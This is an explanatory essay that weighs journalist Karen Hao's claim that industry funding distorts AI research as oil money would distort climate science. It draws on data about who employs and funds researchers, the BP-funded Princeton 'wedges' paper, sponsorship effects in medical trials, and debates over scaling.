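# Karen Hao's comparison of AI research to oil-funded climate science

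## What Hao said and what the comparison claims

Karen Hao is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI). In interviews since 2025, she has argued that companies now fund so much AI research that the public no longer gets a reliable account of the technology from the field. She asks listeners to imagine that fossil-fuel companies paid most climate scientists. She says that nobody would then have an accurate picture of the climate crisis, and that AI research is already in that position. The comparison combines claims about money, research topics, censorship and public knowledge, and some could be true even if others are false.

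Hao trained as a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked at a San Francisco start-up before she became a reporter. In 2019 she spent three days inside OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, for a profile in *MIT Technology Review*. The profile contrasted OpenAI's professed transparency with its secrecy, and the company then refused to talk to her for three years, as she recalled in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025). Her book, *Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*, came out in May 2025. *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the book draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, around 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. In Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI* (2026), Hao described her target as Silicon Valley's "scale-at-all-costs approach", which means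 training ever larger models on ever more data and computer chips. She does not object to AI as such.

The title refers to an analogy between AI companies and colonial empires. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Hidden Forces Driving the AI Boom*, an account of a webinar with Hao, lists the four parallels she draws. The companies claim resources that are not theirs, such as other people's data and creative work. They exploit workers, including Kenyans who sorted violent and sexual text for less than two dollars an hour. They monopolise the production of knowledge. And they present themselves as good empires that must win a race against bad ones.

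The climate comparison belongs to Hao's third parallel, the control of knowledge. The passage of her book that introduces the empire metaphor, reprinted in the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*, omits this parallel. It lists seized resources, exploited labour, a belief in the empire's own superiority, and rivalry with other empires. In her interviews, Hao treats control of knowledge as a separate parallel, and she chose it when the host of Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao* asked which parallel the world most underestimates.

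### The statements in order

Hao discussed the movement of researchers into industry before she compared AI research to climate science. In an earlier interview, Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, she described how Google and Facebook found AI lucrative for uses such as ad targeting and drew in more and more researchers. Her May 2025 conversation with Hendrix covers the empire analogy at length but contains no climate comparison. In September 2025 she told TechCrunch, in an interview reposted as *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, that the industry had captured most of the world's top AI researchers, who were no longer in academia.

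The climate half of the comparison seems to date from the following month. On 8 October 2025, Reveal's podcast episode *The Race to Stop AI's Threats to Democracy* (2025) carried an interview with Hao that *Mother Jones* magazine also published. She said that the companies selling AI now fund most of the people who study it, and that this distorts the basic science of what the systems can do, just as oil money would distort climate science if it paid most climate scientists. She added that companies censor research into how their systems fail, or never let anyone have the resources to begin it. The podcast's producer, the Center for Investigative Reporting, was itself an interested party, since it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft at the time.

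Hao gave her fullest version of the comparison in late 2025 on the podcast Analyse Asia. She said that most AI researchers either work for the industry or get part of their funding from it, and that this often includes academics who have stayed in universities. She likened the effect on knowledge to what one would expect "if most climate scientists were bankrolled by the fossil fuel industry". She said the public lacks a clear view of AI's capabilities and limitations, especially those of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. She also described a consequence for government, saying policymakers tell her that they struggle to find independent experts who could help them write sensible rules or even check what a company has told them. She did not mention censorship in this passage.

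Hao made the argument on *The Diary of a CEO*, a popular interview podcast, on 26 March 2026. The Indie Feed (2026) summarised her as saying that the corporations fund most AI research, set the research agenda, and often censor or silence researchers whose findings are inconvenient.

Academics had compared Big Tech's funding of universities with Big Tobacco's before Hao drew her comparison with climate science. Hers is more ambitious in one respect, because tobacco companies bought influence over part of medical research, whereas the oil companies in her hypothetical pay most climate scientists.

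### The argument step by step

No single interview contains the whole argument. Assembled from all of them, it runs as follows:

1. Companies employ or fund most AI researchers.
2. Their money steers what researchers study.
3. Companies censor findings that they do not like.
4. The public therefore has a false picture of what AI can and cannot do.
5. Policymakers cannot correct that picture, because they have too few independent advisers.

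Industry-funded research is paid for by companies with a stake in the result, and the payment can take several forms. A salary gives the company the most control, because an employer can assign the topic and read the paper before anyone else does. A grant supports a university project for a fixed period. A gift to a laboratory usually comes with no formal conditions, though the professor who receives it may hope for another. Companies also give academics free computing time, which matters a great deal in AI because universities cannot afford to train the largest models themselves. Hao told Democracy Now! that the richest academic laboratories used to train their models on between a couple of chips and a dozen, and Google on perhaps a couple of hundred, while a single model can now take hundreds of thousands.

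Hao's wording, "work for" the industry or "funded in part by" it, covers all of these. It puts a professor with one small gift in the same category as a staff scientist at OpenAI, although a company has far less influence over the professor. Broadening the category makes it easier to show that most researchers belong to it, but we then learn less about their independence from the fact that they belong. Bernard Leong, the host of Analyse Asia, offered an anecdote in support. He had looked up his old colleagues from the Human Genome Project and found that they had all, like him, ended up working for a technology company. This fits Hao's account of where people go, but it isn't evidence about what happened to their findings.

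Funders can change a field's research agenda, the set of questions it spends money and people on, by paying for some questions and leaving others alone. This can happen without anyone falsifying a result or even feeling pressure. In an October 2025 interview with the climate news outlet Drilled, Hao said that before ChatGPT many researchers were trying to build smaller models and to get good results from little data, and that Silicon Valley then abandoned that work in favour of scale. She sees no scientific justification for the change. But researchers also move towards methods that work, and large models turned out to do many things that small ones could not. A shift in the agenda that suits the companies is therefore weak evidence of distortion until someone has separated the effect of the money from that of the results.

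Censorship works differently, through a company's power to delay, edit or block what its researchers publish, known as publication control. The best-known case is Google's dispute with its researcher Timnit Gebru over a paper on the risks of large language models. Somebody knows the finding in a blocked paper, so it may still come out through a leak or a resignation, whereas a study that nobody funded has no finding to leak. To test Hao's claim about censorship, an investigator should look for former employees and internal rules. Testing her claim about the agenda is harder, because it requires counting papers, grants and people, and then deciding what a healthy distribution of topics would look like.

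Peer review, the usual safeguard in science, does little about either problem. Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference sends it to other researchers in the field to judge. These reviewers can catch a bad method or an inflated conclusion, but they see only what authors submit, so they can't notice a study that a company held back or that no one carried out. And if most of the field takes company money, most of the reviewers will too.

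A skewed literature does not necessarily give the public a false picture, because people outside the companies can test any model that is on sale. Rival firms also have a motive to expose one another's exaggerations, and Hao told Analyse Asia that the number of competitors is growing, each arguing that its own version of AI is superior. She would presumably reply that rivals who disagree about whose model is best still share an interest in the public believing in the technology.

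Oil companies have an interest in making climate change look smaller or less urgent than it is, whereas Hao mostly describes AI companies as exaggerating what their technology can do. She told Drilled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, portrays artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the full range of human intelligence, to Congress as a cure for climate change and cancer. She said he presents it to chief executives as an employee they will not have to hire, and to consumers as a friend or an assistant. But a company that keeps its strongest results secret can also lead outsiders to underestimate its models. Hao's phrase "limitations and capabilities" covers both errors, so evidence that the public underrates AI would support her general claim but count against her more usual claim that companies exaggerate.

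Hao says that most of the experts policymakers could consult are "in some way financially tied to the industry", and that the result is an echo chamber. She described to Democracy Now! how this can play out. When senators asked Altman about jobs, copyright and environmental impact, he directed them to the danger of rogue AI systems in the future, and by her account they followed him there. The episode shows a witness changing the subject, but it doesn't establish that the senators went along because there were too few experts without such ties. Whether there were too few depends again on how much money counts as a tie.

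### The climate half is a thought experiment

Governments funded most climate science, and the field reached a clear account of global warming despite the oil industry's efforts to cast doubt on it. Hao's wording allows for this, since she describes an effect that "we would imagine". But because oil companies never paid most climate scientists, there is no record of climate science under majority oil funding to compare with AI research. The comparison draws on an intuition most people already have, which may be sound but is not evidence.

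Firmer evidence for the comparison could come from other industries that paid for a large share of the research on their own products, or from the climate research that oil companies did fund. According to ProPublica's *Carbon Captured*, oil executives in the 1990s publicly denied climate change while quietly paying for university research into remedies that would protect their businesses. They put billions of dollars into leading universities, and scientists there published papers that lent respectability to the solutions the industry preferred. This research was about how to respond to warming, so it fits Hao's claim about the agenda better than her claim that the basic picture becomes false.

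The industry's advisers also understood that it could influence scientists who were not corrupt. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, 2024) quotes a 1978 manual for industries facing regulation, which recommended hiring the leading experts in each field as consultants or giving them research grants. The manual warned against doing this too blatantly, because the experts "must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity". If influence works this way, the sincerity of AI researchers does not refute Hao's comparison.

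Her comparison understates the AI companies' power in one respect. A company that builds a frontier model owns it, and so decides who sees the training data, who may examine the model's inner workings, and which internal versions outsiders hear about. Oil companies have no such control over the atmosphere, which any scientist can study with temperature readings and satellite data. Drug companies are a closer parallel because they own the compounds they pay researchers to test.

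### A weak reading and a strong one

Hao has stated her conclusion at different strengths. In Bianet's *Behind the scenes of the empire of AI*, she said that most AI research is "filtered through the lens of what the companies want". That fits a weak reading, in which company money skews the overall picture because some questions get too little attention and some unwelcome results come out late or never, but plenty of individual papers are still good. She told Analyse Asia that the discipline is "no longer truly scientific", and she told Drilled that AI research is "not actually a science anymore. It's just PR."

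The strong reading needs much more evidence than the weak one. Public relations material serves its sponsor whether or not it is true. If AI research as a whole were like that, companies would rarely publish results that embarrass them, and outsiders who repeated published experiments would often get different results. A steady supply of inconvenient, reproducible findings from company laboratories would refute the strong reading. It would not refute the weak one, because a company can publish some unwelcome results and still hold back others.

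The reasons Hao gave Drilled for the strong reading are also less about funding than about what companies let researchers publish. Technology companies were already paying for much of AI research before ChatGPT, she said, but they had to promise researchers that they could publish, because a scientist's reputation depended on papers and citations. OpenAI then spread the idea that open publication might be dangerous, and other companies found that they could also restrict publication and still keep their best people. Since most researchers already worked for big technology firms by then, the field's output came to depend on what those firms thought the public should know. Outsiders couldn't audit the firms' claims without knowing what data a model was trained on or how it was tested.

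By this account, company money and open science coexisted for years, and the damage came when the companies stopped publishing. Funding alone would then not be enough to turn a science into PR. But it put most of the field's researchers at a handful of companies, which could decide, more or less together, to stop sharing their research.

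## Who pays the researchers

Whether companies pay "most" AI researchers depends on the measure. Companies build nearly all leading models and hire about two-thirds of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, but university researchers still write most papers. Oil companies have never held a comparable position in climate science, although they paid for some of it.

### Oil money in climate science

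Governments pay for most climate science. In the United States, federal agencies run many of the satellites and ocean buoys that supply the data, and federal grants fund much of the university research. The oil industry's share is harder to establish because, as Drilled reported, most university research centres do not publish their donors' names.

A Columbia University faculty committee reported in June 2026 that fossil-fuel companies provided 0.1% of the university's sponsored research funding, meaning money awarded for a particular project, in the financial years 2019 to 2024 (Columbia University, 2026). The companies also gave about 3% of the gifts that support research and other academic work. Staff had to compile much of the data by hand because the university's databases have no label for fossil-fuel companies.

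Those percentages cover the whole university, including medical research, so they probably understate the industry's share of climate research. If climate research made up 5% of Columbia's sponsored research and received all the fossil-fuel money, the industry would still be paying for only 2% of that work. Princeton told Drilled and ProPublica that corporate partnerships make up just over 3% of its research funding, a figure that also covers the whole university and includes companies of every kind. Even where the overall share is low, a company can fund a large programme on one topic, as BP has done with carbon research at Princeton since 2000.

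Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy receives more money from fossil-fuel companies than all the university's other recipients combined. These companies provided roughly 15% of the centre's funding in the 2025 financial year. The centre mostly writes policy papers, so the money funds work on what governments should do about warming more than research on the evidence that warming is happening. The companies give the money as gifts, most of them for general use. The committee considered such gifts riskier than project grants because the university cannot review them for conflicts of interest project by project.

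Jason Bordoff, the centre's founding director, argued in *Statement to Columbia Committee on Research Funding from Fossil Fuel Companies* that the general gifts leave scholars free to choose their topics and reach their own conclusions. He added that Amazon and Google may have self-interested positions on privacy or internet regulation, and that a university that presumed all corporate money to be biased could accept almost none. The committee's chairs said they had found "no conclusive evidence" of undue influence, according to Columbia University's *Report Upholds Values of Academic Freedom and Recommends Additional Transparency* (2026). But the committee mainly reviewed policies, funding data and testimony. It did not itself test whether funded research reached different conclusions, so its finding is only weak evidence that the money had no effect.

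Oil companies have also paid for basic climate science. Drilled and ProPublica reported that Exxon began funding climate research at Columbia's Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory in the late 1970s. The Columbia committee noted that fossil-fuel money had previously supported carbon dioxide sampling in the oceans and fundamental modelling of the atmosphere. By 2022 the industry provided only 0.001% of Lamont-Doherty's funding, according to a student campaign's figure published in Bwog, a Columbia news site.

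In 1991 Exxon funded the launch of MIT's Joint Program on the Science and Policy of Global Change, according to Henry Jacoby, a former co-director. Chevron, Shell and BP later supported the programme, which developed influential climate models. MIT told the reporters that Exxon "did not direct the Joint Program's research agenda". Exxon's support for the university continued for decades. Drilled found a planned gift of $600,000 to MIT for 2016–17 in a US Senate report.

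The think tank Data for Progress estimated in 2023 that fossil-fuel companies had given at least $700 million to 27 American universities over the previous decade. That averages about $2.6 million per university per year, enough to sustain a research centre but small beside a major university's research budget. The amounts varied widely, with the University of California, Berkeley, alone reporting $108 million for 2010 to 2020. Few researchers have studied the effects of such funding. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* reports that Hiltner and her co-authors searched thousands of articles on industry funding of research and found only a handful about oil and gas.

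Climate science could become more dependent on companies. The US government cut research funding sharply in 2025, after the period Columbia's figures cover, and the committee learned of efforts at the university to raise more money from industry.

### Professors and new PhDs in AI

The earlier comparison with Big Tobacco appears in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. They examined the funding of professors at four leading North American computer-science departments and found that more than half of those whose sources they could trace had taken Big Tech money. In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published an analysis in *Science* whose main finding, according to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), was that industry increasingly dominates AI research.

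The Abdallas' figure comes closest to measuring what Hao claims, but it covers only professors in elite departments. Technology companies have the most reason to fund the best-known departments, and professors elsewhere may get much less from them. The figure also predates ChatGPT and, like Hao's wording, counts a single award as a tie to industry.

The jobs that new AI PhDs take give Hao's claim firmer support. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation by Stanford University's HAI institute, includes survey data on AI doctorates in the United States and Canada. In 2024, 442 new AI PhDs took jobs in industry, academia or government, and 288 of them (65%) chose industry. That share was about half in 2010 and peaked at 77% in 2022. It then fell mainly because universities hired more new PhDs, up from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while company hiring rose only from 280 to 288.

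These are a few hundred people a year in two countries. Some of those who join a company will build products and do no research, and first jobs are weak evidence of where the thousands of established researchers work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites earlier work which found that about a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

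### Who writes and funds the papers

Companies account for a much smaller share of papers. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in computer science in 2024. Among those with a known institution, universities produced 68.1%, government bodies 12.4% and companies 11.5%. In the United States, the company share was about a quarter. The count covers many kinds of AI research, including computer vision and robotics, and weights all papers equally regardless of their influence.

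In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, 27.65% of papers published between 2000 and 2024 had at least one author from industry, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025). Only 2.68% came entirely from industry authors, so estimates of industry's share depend heavily on whether joint papers are counted. Joint work was less common at two general AI conferences, where Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, identified 1,919 collaborations between companies and universities among 20,549 papers from 2010 to 2023.

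The share of conference papers with an industry author has also fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) shows that universities remained the largest source of AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2021 to 2025. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024.

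This need not contradict Hao, because a company can employ more researchers while publishing less of their work. Coakley and colleagues suggest that firms may have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products as AI has become more profitable. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may be moving from conferences to their own channels. If so, companies' share of papers could fall while their share of researchers stayed constant or rose, and paper counts cannot establish who employs the field's researchers.

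Authorship also doesn't show the company money that goes to academics. To find it, Gnewuch and Ruas searched for funders in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers named a company as a funder and 51% named a public or non-profit body. The company share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

Ten per cent is a minimum, because authors do not always acknowledge gifts or free computing. Company scientists also rarely acknowledge their salary, so many of their papers are probably among the 39% with no named funder. The share must be higher under the broader definition of industry-funded research, which includes salaries. Even the minimum suggests that company money plays a much larger part in AI than oil money does at Columbia, although the AI figure is based on papers and the Columbia figure on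 dollars.

Hao's claim is about the proportion of all AI researchers who work for a company or take company money, and none of these measures gives that proportion. "Most" is plausible for new North American PhDs and for professors at a few elite departments. The evidence doesn't establish it for the field worldwide, and the large university share of publications counts against it unless a great many academics have undisclosed company funding.

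### Companies own the models and the computers

Industry's dominance is clearest in model building. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it selects for advances in performance, historical significance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI reported that of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies built 87 alone and another five with universities, while academia built one. The list is selective, but it covers the kind of system Hao means when she says that the public lacks a clear view of frontier models.

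Companies can influence even researchers they do not pay, because they own the models. A researcher who refuses company money can study most frontier models only on terms a company sets, and may need to rent a company's computers for any large experiment. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their most expensive models.

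*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how university groups without industrial-scale computing can study smaller models and more efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems, even if they are formally free to try. A public grant would have to be large enough to pay for the computing, and even then it couldn't buy access to a model that the owner keeps private.

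Coakley and colleagues had a mild form of this dependence in their own study of industry's place in AI research, which relied on a model from Google, one of the companies in the field. They needed a language model to read all 56,800 papers and record, among other things, whether any author worked for a company. Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, would have taken too long on their hardware, and they ruled out commercial models that would have cost more than $300 just to process the input text. The Google model had an estimated input cost of about $222. Relying on it probably did little harm, since the team checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model had classified the authors' affiliations correctly in about 96% of them.

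The episode also shows how much outsiders can do for little money. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface that lets customers send requests from their own software. A university group can use this interface to put thousands of questions to a commercial model and measure how often the model makes mistakes, without asking the company for a grant. But the group sees only the answers, and if the company changes or retires the model, nobody outside can repeat the experiment.

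Open-weight models remove some of these limits. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release in 2025, and they allow researchers to examine a model's inner workings, retrain it and keep a permanent copy. Some come from outside the big companies, such as OLMo 3.1 Think 32B from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI. Academics can learn a great deal from open-weight models about how language models work in general, but they cannot be sure that the results hold for larger closed models. For unreleased models, they depend on what the company chooses to report or on the few independent evaluators it admits.

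## How money steers what gets studied

A company can shift a field's conclusions by funding more work from scientists whose methods already favour the company's interests. The philosophers of science Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017).

Suppose researchers disagree about how to test a product for harm. Studies using method A find harm 80% of the time, and studies using method B find it 20% of the time. Five studies of each should produce four findings of harm from A and one from B, so half the literature reports harm. If the manufacturer then funds ten more studies using method B, the fifteen B studies should produce three findings of harm. The share of all studies reporting harm falls to seven out of twenty, or 35%, even though nobody has altered a result.

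The effect can grow over time because productive laboratories train more students. If new researchers adopt each method in proportion to its output, three-quarters of the next generation will use method B. With the same funding, only 26% of their studies will report harm.

Holman and Bruner's real-world example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the quicker method, and Morganroth held the same views before and after he took their money. The method gradually became the default, even for researchers without company money. When one of its early supporters found signs that the drugs had deadly side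 effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Estimates of how many people the drugs had killed start in the tens of thousands. Many company-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the money had corrupted them.

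To rule out unconscious bias as the explanation, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one with a 50% success rate and the other with 45%. Each simulated researcher tests whichever treatment looks better so far and learns from colleagues' results, but their methods differ, and some make the worse treatment look better than it is. A simulated company that sells the worse treatment pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favor it. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, although the money had no direct effect on anyone's beliefs.

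In the simulation, adding a public funder made the problem worse when the funder rewarded the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make them productive. A public funder helped when it ignored company-funded work in judging applicants. A simulation can only show that such a mechanism is possible. This mechanism also requires researchers to disagree about methods, because the company had nobody to select when all the simulated researchers used the same one.

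### BP and the "Wedges" paper

The best-documented case in climate research began in 1999, when BP's chief executive, John Browne, asked his chief scientist to find American research programmes to support. Stanford, MIT and Princeton submitted proposals for BP to choose from. Robert Socolow, a physicist at Princeton, was already interested in carbon capture and storage, the trapping of carbon dioxide from smokestacks and storing of it underground. If it worked, the world could cut emissions while still burning oil, gas and coal.

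In 2000 Princeton won a pledge from BP of roughly $15 million over ten years for a Carbon Mitigation Initiative, run by Socolow and the ecologist Stephen Pacala. Ford added $5 million. The plan divided the work roughly equally among carbon capture, earth science and policy. BP renewed its support three times and gave more than $56 million in total, according to a June 2026 investigation by Drilled and ProPublica. Opperman (2025) reported in *Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative and BP End 25-Year Partnership* that the partnership was due to end by mutual agreement at the end of 2025.

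The initiative's best-known product was a paper that Pacala and Socolow published in *Science* in 2004. They listed 15 ways to cut emissions, from efficient cars to nuclear power, and called each a "wedge" after its shape on a graph. Each would avoid a billion tons of carbon a year by 2054, and seven together would hold emissions flat. Three of the 15 involved carbon capture, and eight relied on fossil fuels in cleaner or more efficient forms. Al Gore used the paper in *An Inconvenient Truth*, the Bush administration cited it in a strategy document, and researchers have cited it thousands of times.

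BP staff commented on the paper throughout its writing. Chris Mottershead, Browne's climate adviser, sent back a near-final draft with the message "Chaps, I have had a go at rewriting the paper." The emails and drafts that Drilled obtained, and the authors' recollections, show which suggestions made it into the final paper.

| What BP suggested | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| Call the slices of the graph "wedges" | Adopted the word and put it in the title |
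| Use a punchier, less academic tone | Pacala rewrote the draft within hours |
| Move a strong line to the opening | Moved it |
| Set emissions in the context of economic growth | Kept the edit |
| Brand the paper jointly with BP | Declined |
| Change certain terms and loosen the timetable for cutting emissions | Refused |
| Describe climate science as "provisional", with "great uncertainties" | Refused |

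The authors refused the changes that would have most damaged the science. Pacala said that BP "tried to cross the line repeatedly" and that he would have made the edits they accepted anyway. He remembered thinking "You're paying the bills, buddy" when Browne proposed the word "wedges". He had offered Mottershead co-authorship, but Mottershead declined.

BP seems to have gained more by selecting these scientists than by editing their paper. Socolow told Drilled that he and his colleagues "were CCS enthusiasts" (carbon capture and storage), and he had held that view before BP arrived, so the edits do not explain the paper's emphasis on the technology. BP's reported insertions also do not include the paper's most questionable statement, that all 15 options were "already deployed at an industrial scale". None of the experts Drilled interviewed could recall a commercial power plant that used carbon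 capture at the time. Pacala replied that the technology's components were in use separately, but conceded that the wording was a "communications compromise".

The funder could also stop paying. Jeff Greenblatt, who worked for Socolow and contributed to the paper, said the programme would probably have lost its funding if it had given fossil fuels no significant role. Socolow agreed that the money probably depended on his support for keeping fossil fuels. According to a renewal document for 2016–2020, the initiative's job was to "invent a future where the fossil fuel industries have not disappeared".

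Socolow and Pacala told *The Daily Princetonian* that the investigation's criticism was "without merit and in error" and that they expected to publish a formal response soon ("Princeton researchers deny allegations that 2004 climate paper was 'significantly shaped'"). They do not seem to have published one by early December 2026. Princeton says that sponsors may review papers before publication to protect confidential or patentable material, but have no right to approve them or revise their conclusions.

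Some critics claim more than the documents support. Pielke (2026), in *Another Pillar of Climate Advocacy Collapses*, says that BP ghost-wrote the paper and that its funding was hidden. But the paper's closing note names BP and Ford as sponsors and thanks Mottershead. Wapner (2026), in *Cautionary Expose of GEP research*, circulates a newsletter that reproduces the note. Readers could not learn from the note how many drafts had gone back and forth. Weinkle, in *Ouroboros*, blames the universities and journals that handled this conflict of interest badly, and thinks the source of the money matters less.

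It is harder to tell what the authors would have written without BP. In *Wedgies*, the economist Tol, who discloses that he once spent time with both men at Princeton, points out that most experts in 2004 also expected too much of carbon capture and too little of renewables. Pacala also had a political motive. In 2008 remarks that Pielke quotes, he said he had wanted to stop the Bush administration from stalling on the grounds that the technology did not exist. Carbon capture had other powerful backers. In *How a Secret Vote by U.N. Scientists Legitimized Carbon Capture*, Worth, Westervelt and Stone (2026) report that Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters pressed the United Nations for a report on it despite the lack of evidence.

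However, Socolow himself said the paper would probably never have existed without BP's money. The company may not have changed his opinion, but it gave him a research centre and a large audience. Caldeira and Hoffert, who had argued in *Science* two years earlier that the world needed to radically restructure its energy system, had no comparable sponsor promoting their paper.

### The sponsorship effect in other fields

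Company-funded studies reach results that suit the funder more often than other studies do, and medicine has the best statistics on this sponsorship effect. Most clinical trials have a named funder and many test similar treatments, so reviewers can group them and compare results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the largest such comparison, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. The review pooled 75 studies that together had compared more than 8,000 trials.

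Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37), according to the summary quoted in True Sustainability School's *background reports*. If half of independent studies found a product effective, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The estimate for harmful side effects was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

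Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies have reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Another part comes from the choice of research question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, the same company's other products, or a different dose of itself. Even a flawless trial of this kind can leave doctors unsure whether a rival's drug is better.

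The size of the effect varies between fields. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others, and research on grains accounted for most of the difference.

These figures don't include studies that nobody carried out. Fabbri and colleagues (2018) examined how industry funding affects the choice of research topics in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, a review of 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics and found that companies favoured work on things they could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed efforts to move whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of alcohol-industry funding, cites the review as evidence that entire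 fields can shift in this way.

In another study by Fabbri and colleagues, 40% of the food-industry projects examined dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. Lack of exercise is bad for people, so all of these projects could be sound, but the public would still hear more about exercise than about processed food.

The evidence on research agendas is less consistent than the evidence on drug trials. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies of university–industry collaboration found a skew towards companies' needs, while others found no significant skew. Many of these studies relied on interviews and surveys, which may miss a funder's influence on a researcher's choice of topic if she hasn't noticed it herself.

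*Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) is the closest test in energy research. The three Columbia economists used software to score the tone of more than a million sentences in reports by 26 university energy centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Centres with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewables. Centres less dependent on such money were more neutral about gas and favoured solar and hydro power.

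Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, reply that the software cannot measure an author's attitude to an energy source, and they allege two further flaws. Bordoff has a stake in the dispute because his Columbia centre takes fossil-fuel money. Their objection about attitude is still reasonable, since a sentence can contain negative words such as "pollution" while recommending gas as the cleaner choice. Even if the scores are right, one cannot tell from them whether the money changed the centres' views or went to centres that already liked gas (industrial selection).

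### Has AI research narrowed?

AI companies could steer research in the same way, by funding people whose methods need what the companies have in abundance, mainly chips and data. Those researchers would publish more and train more students, and their methods would spread, even if no sponsor discouraged anyone from working on small models.

*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found early signs that the field was narrowing. By its measures, the variety of topics had stopped growing. Work involving companies was less varied and more influential than purely academic work. It concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and gave less attention to other techniques, ethics and uses such as health care. The study predates ChatGPT, and the favoured methods may have spread simply because they worked.

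More recent work supports the point about influence. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded conference papers from 2018–2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers that named no funder. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. In Holman and Bruner's model, a favoured method spreads through this kind of influence, but companies also fund researchers who were likely to be cited anyway.

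In safety research, the narrowing affects which harms get studied. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly studied how to train and test models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. There was little work on persuasive or addictive features, or on medical and financial uses. Findings in these neglected areas could embarrass a company that already has a product on sale. Outsiders also lack data on them, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models.

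### Was scale necessary?

Hao's own example of a distorted agenda is the move to ever larger models, for which she sees no scientific justification. But researchers did have some justification at the time. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that a model's errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power grew, which gave researchers reason to expect that a larger model would be better before anyone had built it. The work came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, but other laboratories also tested the curve.

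Company researchers also published evidence that larger models are not always better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a model with a quarter as many parameters as an earlier one, trained on about four times as much data. The smaller model performed better with the same amount of training computation. The result favoured smaller models but did not make training cheaper.

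The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that the investment bought more than publicity. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three over an error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* The same month its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Unlike the early heart-drug trials, which measured a stand-in for what mattered, a proof can be judged directly as valid or not, regardless of who paid for it.

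These results show that the companies' approach works. It is less clear how much of the success is due to scale, because OpenAI is secretive about its leading models. Much of it may come from better training methods.

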